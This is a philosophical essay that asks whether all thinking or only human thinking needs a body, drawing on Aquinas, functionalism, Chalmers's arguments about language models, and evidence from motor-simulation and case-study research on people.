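# Does All Thinking Need a Body, or Only Human Thinking?

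## Two claims about minds and bodies

Embodied cognition is a research programme in psychology, philosophy, linguistics and robotics. Its members think the body plays a much larger part in thinking than scientists used to allow. They oppose the view, which took hold in the mid-twentieth century, that the mind works like a computer. On that view, the senses turn the world into symbols, the brain transforms the symbols by rules, and the body carries out the resulting orders. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*. On the older view, a player would look at the pieces, solve the whole puzzle in the head and then send instructions to the hands. On the newer view, a player picks pieces up, turns them round and tries them against the gap, and handling them is part of working out where they fit.

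Since academic meetings in 2006 and 2007, researchers have often grouped this work with related work under the label 4E cognition. The four Es are embodied, embedded, extended and enacted. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) defines them for one mental phenomenon at a time. Roughly, a phenomenon such as understanding a sentence is embodied if bodily processes are part of it, and embedded if it depends causally on tools or surroundings. It is extended if the tools themselves are part of it, as a notebook might be part of the memory of a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in it. It is enacted if the agent's abilities to act are part of it.

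People who work under these labels make two different claims. The human claim is that human thinking depends on the human body. The general claim is that nothing could think without having a body. Someone could accept the human claim because of experiments with people and have no opinion about the general one, which also covers animals, gods, Martians and machines.

The two claims are easily confused, even in standard reference works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, all conceptions of embodied cognition include the claim that "one necessary condition for cognition is embodiment". Taken literally, this means that all thinking needs a body. But the article's evidence comes from particular creatures and devices: four infants learning to reach for toys, a robot that collected empty soda cans, and a painter who lost his colour vision. The infants' behaviour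 is evidence about how infants learn to reach, but it has no obvious bearing on whether something without arms could think.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) is more carefully worded. It defines cognition as embodied if it is "deeply dependent" on the agent's body, which must play a significant role beyond the brain's. A reader can accept this definition and still suppose that only some cognition is embodied. But the entry later says that without the body's involvement in sensing and acting "thoughts would be empty", and it doesn't specify whose thoughts. This is a strong version of the human claim if it refers only to human thoughts, but it repeats the general claim if it refers to any thinker's.

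### Scope and force

The two claims differ in both scope and force, and it helps to vary these separately. Scope is the range of thinkers a claim covers, which may be human beings, animals, all actual thinkers or all possible ones. Force is how strongly the claim holds. It may hold merely as a matter of fact, by a law of nature, in every possible case, or through the meaning of the words alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" does.

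Let Hx mean "x is human", Tx "x thinks" and Bx "x has a body", with ∀x for "for all x" and □ for "necessarily". In its plainest form, the human claim is ∀x ((Hx ∧ Tx) → Bx), meaning that for all x, if x is human and thinks, x has a body. The general claim is □∀x (Tx → Bx), meaning that necessarily, for all x, if x thinks, x has a body. Each claim can be written with or without □, which gives four combinations.

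| Scope | As a matter of fact | Necessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings | ∀x ((Hx ∧ Tx) → Bx). Every human being who thinks has a body (the human claim). | □∀x ((Hx ∧ Tx) → Bx). No human being could think without a body. |
| All thinkers | ∀x (Tx → Bx). Everything that in fact thinks has a body. | □∀x (Tx → Bx). Nothing could think without a body (the general claim). |

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, makes the same distinction about a related thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. His "human" version covers only humans, and his "unrestricted" version covers all possible thinkers. It concerns senses rather than bodies as such, but Chalmers counts bodily senses, such as awareness of where one's limbs are, so that the thesis covers the views of many theorists who ground all thought in the body.

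People who make the human claim mean that the thinking *depends* on the body, which no arrow in the formulas between "thinks" and "has a body" can express. The top left cell of the table is true simply because every living human being has a body, whether or not he or she is thinking, just as every human thinker has a skeleton. Chalmers says something similar about sensing. He thinks the more fundamental question is whether the capacity to sense grounds thought, but he argues about whether a thinker without senses is possible, because that question is simpler and because a single such possible thinker would show that thought need not rest on the senses. Even a proof that every possible thinker has a body, however, would not show that the body contributes anything to the thinking.

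### What depends on the body, and how

Thinking can depend on the body causally, meaning that the body influences thinking without being part of it, or constitutively, meaning that bodily processes are part of the thinking. Newen and Gallagher illustrate the difference with a car, which needs fuel to run but has a motor as one of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer *Embodied Cognition* entry uses the example of a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder ends up in it.

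Nobody disputes that human thought depends causally on the body. A person without oxygen, for example, soon stops thinking. Specialists disagree about constitution, or whether bodily processes are part of thought itself. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have accused their opponents of inferring constitution from causal dependence too quickly. They point out that the surface of a bowling alley affects how the ball spins, but the spinning does not spread into the floor. Similarly, a close causal connection between a gesture and a thought would not make the gesture part of the thought.

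Whether the general claim follows from a claim about constitution depends on what "constitute" means. In what Newen and Gallagher describe as the classical sense, a feature constitutes a process only if it belongs to whatever realises that process in all possible worlds, so necessity is part of the definition. Experiments cannot establish this, because they can only show that a bodily process is present and contributes in the people tested. Other theorists, Gallagher among them, use a looser sense, in which brain, body and surroundings together constitute cognition when each keeps acting on the others. Experiments can support that claim, but it does not imply that all thinking needs a body, just as baking powder can be part of one scone while another is raised with soda and buttermilk.

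Authors use "strong" and "weak" embodiment to mean different things. For Newen and Gallagher, a mental phenomenon is weakly embodied if the brain's sensory and motor areas help to constitute it, and strongly embodied if something outside the brain does, such as posture or the gut. Chalmers's strong thesis is that *all* thinking consists partly of bodily processes, and his weak thesis is that *some* does. A finding could therefore support strong embodiment in Newen and Gallagher's sense but only Chalmers's weak thesis.

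An argument that the mind needs a body also has to specify which mental capacity needs it, because the argument can be sound for one capacity and fail for another. Chalmers uses "thinking" to cover acts such as judging and wondering, along with standing states such as belief and desire, and he takes judging as the central case. Perceiving the weight of a cup plausibly requires something like a hand, but that tells us little about whether judging a proof to be sound does. Understanding may depend on the body for some subjects and not for others. An argument that only a living body can be conscious bears on thought only if thought has to be conscious, which some philosophers deny.

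### From a claim about minds to a claim about a machine

A critic might argue that a certain machine, m, does not think because it has no body. Every computer is a physical object, so the critic must explain what "body" means, but we can assume for now that there is such an explanation and that m has no body in that sense. The argument is then short if we accept the general claim that, necessarily, everything that thinks has a body. This claim implies that if m thinks, m has a body. Since m has no body, it does not think.

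The human claim, used instead, implies only that m has a body if m is human and thinks. Since m has no body, m is not both human and thinking. We already knew that because m is not human, so the human claim leaves open whether m thinks.

Even if the human claim holds necessarily, so that no human being could possibly think without a body, it does not follow that all thinking needs a body. Necessity extends the claim to every possible situation, but in each one the claim still covers only humans. A critic may offer the human claim as *evidence* for a wider one, but that is a further argument, and it needs a reason to expect other thinkers to resemble us in this respect.

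Critics of present-day AI argue in this general form. Chalmers sets out one version against language models, the systems behind chatbots. In this version, the models lack sensory capacities and genuine thought requires sensory capacities, so the models lack genuine thought. The conclusion follows only if the second premise covers more than people, and some critics explicitly make that broader claim, whether or not it is true. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, whom Chalmers quotes, wrote in 2023 that what words mean has to rest on perceiving and acting, for AI as well as for people.

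The general claim, though, is stronger than a critic of machine minds needs. Suppose it were a law of nature that whatever thinks has a body, just as it is a law that nothing travels faster than light. The general claim as stated would still be false, because a being under other laws might think without a body. But every machine that anyone could build would be subject to our laws, so the critic's conclusion would hold for all of them, whatever is true of gods and angels.

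The bottom left cell of the table contains the claim that, as a bare matter of fact, every actual thinker has a body. If true, this would also imply that the bodiless machine does not think, since the machine is an actual thing. But we could not be sure of the claim without already being sure that the machine does not think, which is the question at issue. Induction from past cases does not solve this problem by itself. Every thinker known before computers had a body, but each also had parents, and hardly anyone would infer from that record alone that a thing without parents cannot think. To treat the body differently from the parents, we need some reason to believe that thinking depends on something the body does, and then we are no longer relying on the bare fact.

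The strongest force the claim can have is truth by the meaning of its words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes embodiment as the way "an organism's sensorimotor capacities" let it deal with its surroundings. If someone defines cognition as what organisms do when they deal with their surroundings in this way, then a machine that is not an organism has no cognition, by definition. This makes the claim easy to establish, but it leaves open whether the machine thinks in the sense people were wondering about.

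Much of the work on embodiment concerns a different claim, the likeness claim, which holds that a mind like ours requires a body like ours. The same article gives the example of a child who wants a ball and uses her hands, or perhaps her feet, while a puppy takes it in its mouth. On the embodied view, these different ways of handling the ball lead to different ways of understanding what a ball is. Newen and Gallagher compare human eyes with a horse's. Human eyes face forward and their fields overlap across roughly 135 degrees, which gives good depth perception. A horse's eyes are at the sides of its head, so it sees almost all the way round but has a much narrower region of overlap. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the likeness claim as one of the programme's three main themes, and states it as the idea that differently embodied organisms would understand their surroundings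 differently.

The likeness claim allows for other kinds of mind, and its usual examples assume that some exist, since the puppy has a mind too. It implies that a machine without a body does not think as we do. Newen and Gallagher reason this way about Sophia, a robot that runs on a language model and can show a frightened face. Sophia lacks bodily arousal and conscious feeling, two of seven features they list as typical of emotions. They suggest that the robot nonetheless has a new type of fear if researchers decide that the remaining features are enough.

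### Aristotle and Aquinas on thinkers without bodies

Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the human claim but rejected the general one. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, and Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. Chalmers reports that both nevertheless reject the general claim, since they allow that angels and God think without being able to sense. The remark about angels fits Aquinas better than Aristotle, whose bodiless thinker is a god. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argues for an eternal, unmovable substance that has no size and is separate from sensible things, and then asks what the divine thought thinks about.

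Aquinas's reasons show where the human claim stops. In the article of the *Summa Theologiae* titled *Whether the intellect can actually understand through the intelligible species*, he argues that human beings cannot understand anything without turning to "phantasms", the images of particular things that the imagination supplies. First, he points out that injury to the body disturbs thought. A person in a frenzy, or in a lethargy that stops the memory, can no longer think about things he understood before. Aquinas holds that the intellect itself uses no bodily organ, so he infers that it must need the help of powers that do, namely imagination and memory. Second, he points to something anyone can observe, which is that a person trying to understand something forms images to serve as examples, and a good teacher provides such examples.

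He then explains why by appealing to what human beings know. The natural object of a human intellect is the nature of some material thing, such as a stone or a horse. Such natures exist only in individual stones and horses, which we reach through the senses and the imagination. An angel's intellect has a different object, a substance separate from matter, so this reason for needing images does not apply to it.

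The companion article, *Whether the angels have bodies naturally united to them?*, uses wings as an analogy. Some animals have wings, but wings are not part of being an animal, so there are animals without them. Likewise, Aquinas argues, having a body is not part of being an intellectual being. Human souls have bodies because they start out without knowledge and must gather it through the senses. He adds that any kind with imperfect members must also have perfect ones, and concludes that bodiless intellects exist. Few readers today will accept that principle, or the premise that understanding is not the act of any body. Even if both are rejected, a need that comes from the human way of getting knowledge still applies only to beings that get knowledge that way.

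Even for human beings, Aquinas's claim is something like a law about embodied life rather than a strict necessity. He writes that thinking without images is impossible "in the present state of life", but in a later article of the *Summa* he maintains that the soul can understand apart from the body after death. It then turns to purely intelligible objects, as angels do, although this is not natural to it.

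He also seems to have held a version of the likeness claim. Many scholars have read him as saying that humans and angels do the same thing with different degrees of skill. Cory, in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, disagrees. She argues that the two kinds of intellect grasp different kinds of universal (a universal is what many things have in common, such as being a dog), and that their acts of knowing differ in kind, much as hearing differs from seeing. If she is right, Aquinas believed that having a body shapes even the most abstract human thought, though he also firmly believed that some thinkers have no body.

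### Functionalism

Philosophers who doubt that thought needs any particular material now usually appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states. A clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal. If beliefs are like that, neurons might realise a belief in one creature and silicon might realise the same belief in another. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Wheeler notes that it is a claim about what is possible in principle, and holds even if only one kind of material realises mental states in the actual world. A functionalist can therefore agree that every thinker so far has been made of flesh and still reject the general claim.

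Functionalism does not by itself rule out a role for the body. Wheeler borrows a contrast between two ways of taking the body seriously from Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science. On the body-centred view, flesh contributes something that nothing else could. Extended functionalism holds that the system carrying out the functions includes the body and surroundings as well as the brain, but that what matters about each part is still the job it does. An extended functionalist may believe that the body's job is indispensable, but anything that did the same job would serve, whatever it was made of.

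Wheeler gives an example of why it is hard to decide between the two views by experiment. Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer studied robots that had to stay close to large cylinders and avoid small ones. The difference in size showed up only in relations among the raw sensor readings, and common learning programs fail on problems of that sort. Clark and Chris Thornton had proposed that a learner must first recode the data internally. Most of the controllers that evolved for Scheier and Pfeifer's robots instead drove the robot in circles around an object, which produced regular readings that were easy to learn from. A body-centred theorist can say that movement replaced computation here, a strategy open only to agents with a suitable body, while a functionalist can say that circling and internal recoding did the same job in two ways. Wheeler thinks both interpretations are possible and chooses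 functionalism on philosophical grounds.

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has pointed out that combining functionalism with embodiment is awkward, according to the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Functionalist arguments are among the main supports for the idea that notebooks and other tools can be parts of a mind. But these arguments depend on it not mattering what a mind is made of, so they succeed to the extent that bodies, as bodies, do not matter. Someone who uses them to extend the human mind into a notebook has given up one reason for denying that a machine can have a mind.

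### Necessities that investigation uncovers

A study of actual thinkers might, in one way, tell us about all possible thinkers. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word "water". Yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that water is necessarily H2O. On this view, a liquid on a distant planet that looked and tasted like water but consisted of other molecules would not be water. So a truth can hold in every possible case even though we can discover it only by investigation.

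Thinking may also have a hidden nature. Chalmers considers this the most important kind of threat to his view that there could be thinkers without senses. Scientists might find that all actual thinking, or at least every clear human case, involves some underlying state T, and that T requires the capacity to sense. They might then identify thinking with T, as chemists identified water with H2O. A Martian or a computer without T would only be doing something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". If T required a body instead, the same reasoning would lead from laboratory work on people to the general claim that all thinking needs a body.

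The weak step is identifying thinking with T. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a chemist who had analysed only jadeite might have wrongly claimed to have found the essence of jade. Until recently, all the clear samples of thinking came from human beings and related animals. Even if researchers establish that T is present in all of those samples, they cannot tell from them alone whether thinking has one underlying nature, like water, or more than one, like jade. Chalmers answers that our concept of thinking is less centred on human beings than the argument requires, so Martians who met every ordinary condition for thinking would simply be thinking. He also sees no good candidate for T in present cognitive science.

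He adds that even if schminking were not thinking, a machine that schminked would be on a par with a human being who thought. This claim is less secure because it depends on what else T does. If T made human thought conscious, a machine without T might lack consciousness, and the difference between thinking and schminking would be more than verbal.

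## Experiments and case reports on human beings

Most of the laboratory evidence for the claim that human thinking needs a body comes from research on language. Many of these researchers think people understand language by simulation. On this view, someone who hears a sentence about serving a volleyball partly re-enacts the serve, using brain systems that would also control a real one. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg, in *Few Believe the World is Flat*, extends the idea to all cognition, including abstract thought. He states it as a claim about cognition in general, but the experiments he relies on tested people. Later work has cast doubt on some of those experiments even as evidence about people.

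### Handing over a pen

Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. Participants read sentences that described something moving towards them ("Art handed you the pen") or away from them ("You handed Art the pen"), mixed with sentences that made no sense. They judged whether each sentence made sense and answered by moving a hand to a button. For half of them, the "yes" button was nearer the body than the hand's starting position, and for the other half it was farther away. People answered faster when the hand moved in the same direction as the object in the sentence. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that readers simulate the transfer to understand it, and that the simulation speeds up a movement in the same direction.

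The effect was large, at about 9 percent of the average response time in two experiments. In the first, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds and the average response time was about 1,766. In the second, the effect was 170 milliseconds and the average was 1,871. This is similar in size to well-established effects, such as people recognizing "nurse" faster after "doctor".

A much larger study, *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021), did not find the effect. The team ran one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. They recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278, after excluding left-handers, people who made many errors and non-native speakers with weaker English. Participants heard the sentences through headphones while holding down a central key. If a sentence made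 sense, they let go and pressed a nearer or farther key, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how long they took to let go. The team decided in advance that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter, and that only one above 100 milliseconds would fit the earlier literature.

These were the average times for the 903 native speakers of English:

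| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

The two conditions in which the hand and the pen moved in the same direction averaged 1,935 milliseconds, as did the two in which they moved in opposite directions. Using a statistical model, the team estimated that the true effect was within about half a percent of zero. The result for the 375 non-native speakers was also close to zero, but less reliable because the team had to discard many more misjudged sentences. None of the 18 laboratories found a significant effect.

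Glenberg and Kaschak both co-wrote the replication. It used a 2006 version of the task, so a defender of the original study might blame the changes. But the psychologist Megan Papesh had already reported nine experiments, the last two of which closely copied the 2002 design, and eight of the nine failed to produce the effect.

Morey and colleagues think their result undermines confidence in behavioural experiments of this type, but has no clear implications for brain imaging or for experiments with quite different methods. That is fair, though it means the case for simulation now depends more on those other methods.

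### Does motor activity help people understand?

In the best-known imaging study, from 2004, Olaf Hauk and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, has separate regions for different parts of the body. Words for mouth, hand and leg actions each raised activity in the region for that body part. Some later researchers found a less clear pattern. Postle and colleagues, for instance, found activity next to the motor cortex for action words in general, but no strong evidence that its location depended on the body part involved.

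Even a perfect map would not show whether activity in the leg region is part of understanding "kick" or a result of it, a problem Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised in 2008. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell will salivate when it hears one, but it does not recognise the bell by salivating. In the same way, a person might understand "kick" using a system that has nothing to do with movement, and activity might then spread to the leg region because the two are connected. A scanner would show activity in the leg region either way. According to Masson (2015), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Embodiment*, Mahon himself holds that symbolic thought is the foundation of cognition and does not depend on representations of sensing and moving.

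Defenders of simulation often reply that the motor activity comes too early to be an after-effect. *The Motor System Contributes to Comprehension of Abstract Language* reports electrical activity in the motor system shortly after the key words of a sentence, perhaps too soon for conscious imagining. It also cites Friedemann Pulvermüller's finding that when people listen to words, the motor system becomes active within about 20 milliseconds of the peak in the brain's hearing areas. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people first understand the sentence and then picture the action, but a weaker answer to Mahon, because a side effect can be fast too. The measurements also disagree. Liuba Papeo and colleagues found that action words did not change the excitability of the hand region until about half a second after the word appeared.

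Interfering with the motor system is a better way to find out whether it contributes. Glenberg describes an experiment in which people moved 600 beans, one at a time, from one container to another. Afterwards they were slower to understand sentences about transfer in the same direction. In another experiment, David Havas and colleagues tested women who had received cosmetic Botox injections in the muscle used for frowning. With the muscle paralysed, the women took longer to understand sentences about sad and angry situations, but not happy ones.

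If these results hold up, they show that changing the body can change comprehension, which imaging cannot show. However, the bean experiment used the same kind of sentence as the tests in which 18 laboratories failed to find the predicted effect, so it would be unwise to rely on its result until someone repeats it on a similar scale.

### Stimulating the motor cortex

Researchers can also interfere with the brain directly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head delivers magnetic pulses that briefly disturb the cortex beneath it. If the hand region helps people understand "write", disturbing it should affect how they process that word but not "believe".

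Vukovic, Feurra and colleagues (2017), in *Primary motor cortex functionally contributes to language comprehension*, tried this with 28 right-handed Russian speakers. They delivered four pulses within 200 milliseconds of a word's appearance. In one task, participants decided whether a string of letters was a real word, which they could do without thinking much about its meaning. In the other, they decided whether a word was concrete or abstract. Stimulating the hand region in the left hemisphere slowed responses to hand-action words and sped up responses to abstract ones, but only in the task that required participants to consider meaning. Stimulating the hand region in the right hemisphere, the control, did not have this effect.

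The simulation view predicts this pattern, but all the concrete words in the meaning task were hand-action words, so the stimulation may have made it harder to recognise any word as concrete, whether or not it had to do with hands. Including concrete words unrelated to hands, such as "cloud", would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Reilly, Howerton and Desai (2019), in *Time-Course of Motor Involvement in Literal and Metaphoric Action Sentence Processing*, extended the method to figurative language. They analysed results from 24 people who judged whether sentences made sense. Some sentences used a hand verb literally, as when a craftsman lifts a pebble, and others used one figuratively, as when a discovery lifts a nation out of poverty. A single pulse 300 milliseconds after the verb impaired comprehension of both kinds. If this is right, the motor cortex helps us understand some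 sentences that describe no bodily movement.

Other stimulation studies found different effects. *The Body of Evidence* describes an experiment by Pulvermüller and colleagues in which stimulating the hand region made people faster to recognise arm-related words, and stimulating the leg region did the same for leg words. In *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing*, Papeo and colleagues found that stimulation slowed judgements about the meaning of verbs that did not describe actions. The strength and timing of the pulses can explain some of these differences. But if slower responses, faster responses and effects on words unrelated to action can all count as signs that motor regions are involved, the prediction is fairly easy to satisfy.

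Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, assessed the strength of the published evidence as a whole. They found 43 studies, 40 of which supported the embodied view. As an example of how fragile the findings can be, they cite a 2005 study by Giovanni Buccino and colleagues, which reported that sentences about hand and foot actions *reduced* the response of the matching muscles to stimulation. A larger replication found an *increase* for the hand and no effect for the foot.

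*Worse than expected* (Solana and Santiago, 2023), a second analysis of the same studies, estimated their statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of the size actually present. For the studies that reported significant results, the estimate was about 20 percent, so exact repetitions would succeed only about one time in five. The estimate is rough, ranging from 3 to 39 percent in the main analysis, but even 39 percent is poor. The average study had fewer than 23 participants, and researchers had registered their plans in advance for only one of the 43. The analysis also suggested that there were six to ten unreported non-significant results for every published significant one. Solana and Santiago doubt that hundreds of finished experiments went unreported. They think it more likely that researchers tried several ways of analysing their data and reported those that gave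 significant results, often without realising that this was a problem. The experiment by Vukovic and colleagues is one of the 43 studies.

The same group then ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex in construing meaning* (Solana, Escámez and colleagues, 2024). Participants read phrases such as "turning off the light" and chose between a concrete interpretation ("flipping a switch") and an abstract one ("going to sleep"). According to CIMCYC, the research centre in Granada where members of the team work, 30 people took part. Before the task, they received stimulation either over the hand region of the motor cortex or, as a control, over the top of the head. Disrupting the hand region did not push people towards the abstract interpretation more for hand phrases than for foot phrases, which it should have done if people use that region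 to understand what hand actions involve. The data were more than 30 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one, and muscle recordings indicated that the stimulation had worked.

This does not directly contradict the Russian experiment, which measured how fast people answered rather than which meaning they chose. There could be a small effect on speed without any effect on interpretation. Still, the best-controlled studies of movement and language have so far found the smallest effects. The claim that people need the motor cortex to understand action words goes well beyond the evidence.

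These experiments are also indirect evidence about the body, because the motor cortex is inside the skull. If it turned out to be part of understanding, this would support what Newen and Gallagher call weak embodiment, in which thinking relies on the brain's sensory and motor areas. A defender of the human claim would still have to connect those areas to the rest of the body, for instance by arguing that they could not have developed without limbs to control.

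### Concepts and the senses

The motor experiments are part of a larger dispute over what human concepts consist of. Psychologists call a representation modal if it belongs to a particular sense or to movement, as a visual image of a strawberry does, and amodal if it does not. Chalmers, drawing on a recent review by Barbara Kaup and colleagues, says the current consensus is that both kinds play central roles in human thinking. He says the evidence strongly favours amodal representations for abstract subjects such as mathematics. A minority, including the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, have argued that even abstract concepts have a sensory basis.

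People use abstract words all the time, so these words are more than a marginal problem for the minority view. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, reports an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word utterance has a 73 percent chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea". It is hard to say which sights or movements someone would simulate to understand "chance" or "especially". One common suggestion, discussed in the next section, is that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors drawn from the body.

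Trott favours hybrid theories, in which people draw on sensory experience and on patterns in language to different degrees for different words. In a 2018 study, researchers built a computer model that could use both a large body of text and a large collection of images to predict which words people would judge similar in meaning. It did best with concrete words when it relied mainly on images, and best with abstract words when it relied mainly on text. This fits a hybrid theory, although a model can predict people's judgements without arriving at them the way people do.

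Bodily experience can nevertheless help people to *learn* something abstract. Glenberg describes an experiment by Carly Kontra and colleagues on angular momentum, the quantity that makes a spinning wheel resist being tilted. Participants read an explanation and took a test. Some then held and tilted spinning bicycle wheels while their partners watched. Only those who had held the wheels improved on a second test. Holding the wheels clearly helped them learn, but this doesn't show whether they were still using their motor systems when they thought about angular momentum. In a version with brain imaging, activity in motor regions during the second test correlated with scores at 0.58, but Mahon's objection to the other imaging studies applies here too.

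### People who lack part of the usual body

If thinking about a subject requires a certain bodily feature, people without that feature should be unable to think about that subject. Studying them therefore directly tests whether the feature is necessary, which experiments on typical volunteers can rarely do.

Glenberg thinks people often work out what someone else is trying to do through motor resonance, in which watching an action activates neurons that the watcher would use to perform it. He says this requires the ability to perform the action. His evidence includes an experiment by Jessica Sommerville and colleagues on three-month-old infants, who are normally too young to pick things up. Some played with toys while wearing mittens covered in Velcro, so that a toy stuck when they swiped at it. All the infants then watched a mittened hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest.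 The infants who had worn the mittens paid much more attention when the hand then reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the old one. The other infants showed no such difference. Apparently a little practice at grasping had helped the first group to see a reach as aimed at something.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested whether such practice is necessary in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). Their participants were born with no arms or with severely shortened ones, so they had never performed most of the hand actions they were shown. Across eight experiments, and with some variation between individuals, they recognised, anticipated and remembered these actions as efficiently as people with typical arms. Like people with typical arms, they also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it was, but not when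 the position ahead would be awkward for a human arm to reach. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that viewers were simulating the movement with their own arms.

A defender of motor resonance could suggest that these participants simulated the actions with their feet, which some people without arms use very skilfully. That would preserve a role for limbs in general but give up the claim that a person needs arms to understand what arms do. The infants' results are compatible with this, since grasping can be a good way to learn what a reach is for without being the only way.

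Glenberg cites a study that does not favour the critics. It tested people who had lost the use of their legs in accidents. Their eyesight was mostly unaffected, but they had great difficulty with films in which a walking person appears only as a few moving points of light. Perhaps people born without arms learn another way to recognise arm movements, whereas people who have always relied on their motor system to recognise walking cannot easily change. If so, whether a person needs the motor system to recognise a movement depends partly on his or her history.

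In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerves that carry touch and the sense of limb position from everywhere below his neck. His muscles still worked, and he could still feel pain and temperature, but at first he could not control his movements. Over many months he taught himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. If the lights went out, he was liable to fall. The neurologist Jonathan Cole, who worked with him for years, told his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon*. Waterman's speech and intelligence survived. In tests where he could not see his hands, he could still gesture in time with his speech, but he could not reliably handle objects.

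There was at least one subtler loss. Simone Bosbach and colleagues (2005) showed Waterman and a woman with a similar condition films of people lifting boxes, some of whom had been misled about how heavy a box was. The two were worse than other viewers at telling from the movement what weight the lifter had expected. This is good evidence that feeling one's own body contributes to a particular skill in understanding others. The contribution can be narrow, however, since in other respects both of them plainly continued to think about people and much else.

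People with locked-in syndrome have lost nearly all movement, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. Most can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby composed a book in this state, blinking his left eye to choose letters as an assistant read out the alphabet. Caroline Schnakers and colleagues (2008) tested patients' memory, attention, vocabulary and reasoning with questions they could answer with their eyes. These abilities were largely intact in patients whose damage was confined to the brainstem. Massimiliano Conson and colleagues (2008) found that locked-in patients had specific trouble with tasks that involve imagining a hand in motion. So losing movement may weaken thinking about movement but leave most other thinking intact.

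John Locke claimed in the seventeenth century that someone who has never seen cannot understand colour, and researchers can test this with people blind from birth. Trott describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people two questions about a range of objects. The first was what colour a thing commonly is, and sighted people agreed with one another more often than blind people did. The second was how likely two examples of the same thing, picked at random, would be to have the same colour, and the two groups' answers did not differ. Both judged that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might well not. They also gave similar reasons, explaining the colours of natural things by growth or evolution and those of artefacts by what people want from them.

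Even some mistakes showed a sensible understanding of how an animal's colour might help it to survive. Sighted participants explained that polar bears have white fur for camouflage in the snow. Some blind participants thought the fur was black, and explained that this would help the bears to absorb heat.

The study shows that people can do a good deal of reasoning about colour without ever having seen it, though it does not show that a blind person knows what red looks like. Blind people have touch, hearing and a lifetime of conversation with sighted people, so their knowledge might still rest indirectly on the other senses. Trott writes that, on the evidence so far, this does not seem to be how they know about colour. Kim, Bedny and others propose that blind people learn much of it from language, which they combine with what they already understand about why things are as they are.

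Trott also mentions people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will but understand language well. They are an obvious problem for Aquinas's claim that a person trying to understand something forms images, which he thought anyone could confirm by introspection. They are less of a problem for modern simulation theorists, who say simulation is often unconscious. Trott knew of little research on whether people with aphantasia show the usual signs of simulation.

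Each of these cases can refute a claim that human thinking needs one particular thing, such as arms, sight or voluntary movement. Together they do not show that human thinking needs no body at all, because a person might be able to think without any one of these things but not without all of them. Waterman could see, Bauby could hear, and most of these people had years of ordinary bodily life before their injuries. All of them had a beating heart and a brain that regulated it.

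A person who had lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones, would provide a more severe test of the claim that human thinking needs a body, but Chalmers says he knows of no one like this. He thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think, at least with present medicine. If he is right, that would tell us something about how human minds develop, but not whether something that didn't have to develop as a human child does would face the same obstacle.

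### From human beings to all thinkers

Suppose that the human evidence were much better than it is, and that every human being clearly needed a body in order to think. How much should this raise our confidence that *all* thinkers need one? We can start with the simplest observation, which is that every thinker known before computers had a body. Call this observation E, and call the general claim G. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,

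odds of G after learning E = odds of G before × P(E | G) / P(E | not-G).

Here P(E | G) is the probability of E if G is true, and P(E | not-G) is its probability if G is false. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. E supports G strongly if the ratio is well above 1 and makes little difference if it is close to 1.

If G is true and nothing can think without a body, every known thinker was certain to have one, so P(E | G) is 1. Even if G is false and bodiless thinkers are possible, we should expect every thinker produced by evolution to have a body, because natural selection works on organisms that have to feed, survive and reproduce. P(E | not-G) might then be 0.99, making the likelihood ratio about 1.01. Someone who began with 30 percent confidence in G should end with about 30.2 percent.

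The billions of humans who have been thinkers are only weak evidence that all thinking needs a body, because evolution would have given them bodies even if some thinking doesn't need one. Discovering intelligent animals on another planet would add little, because if they had evolved too, we would expect them to have bodies either way.

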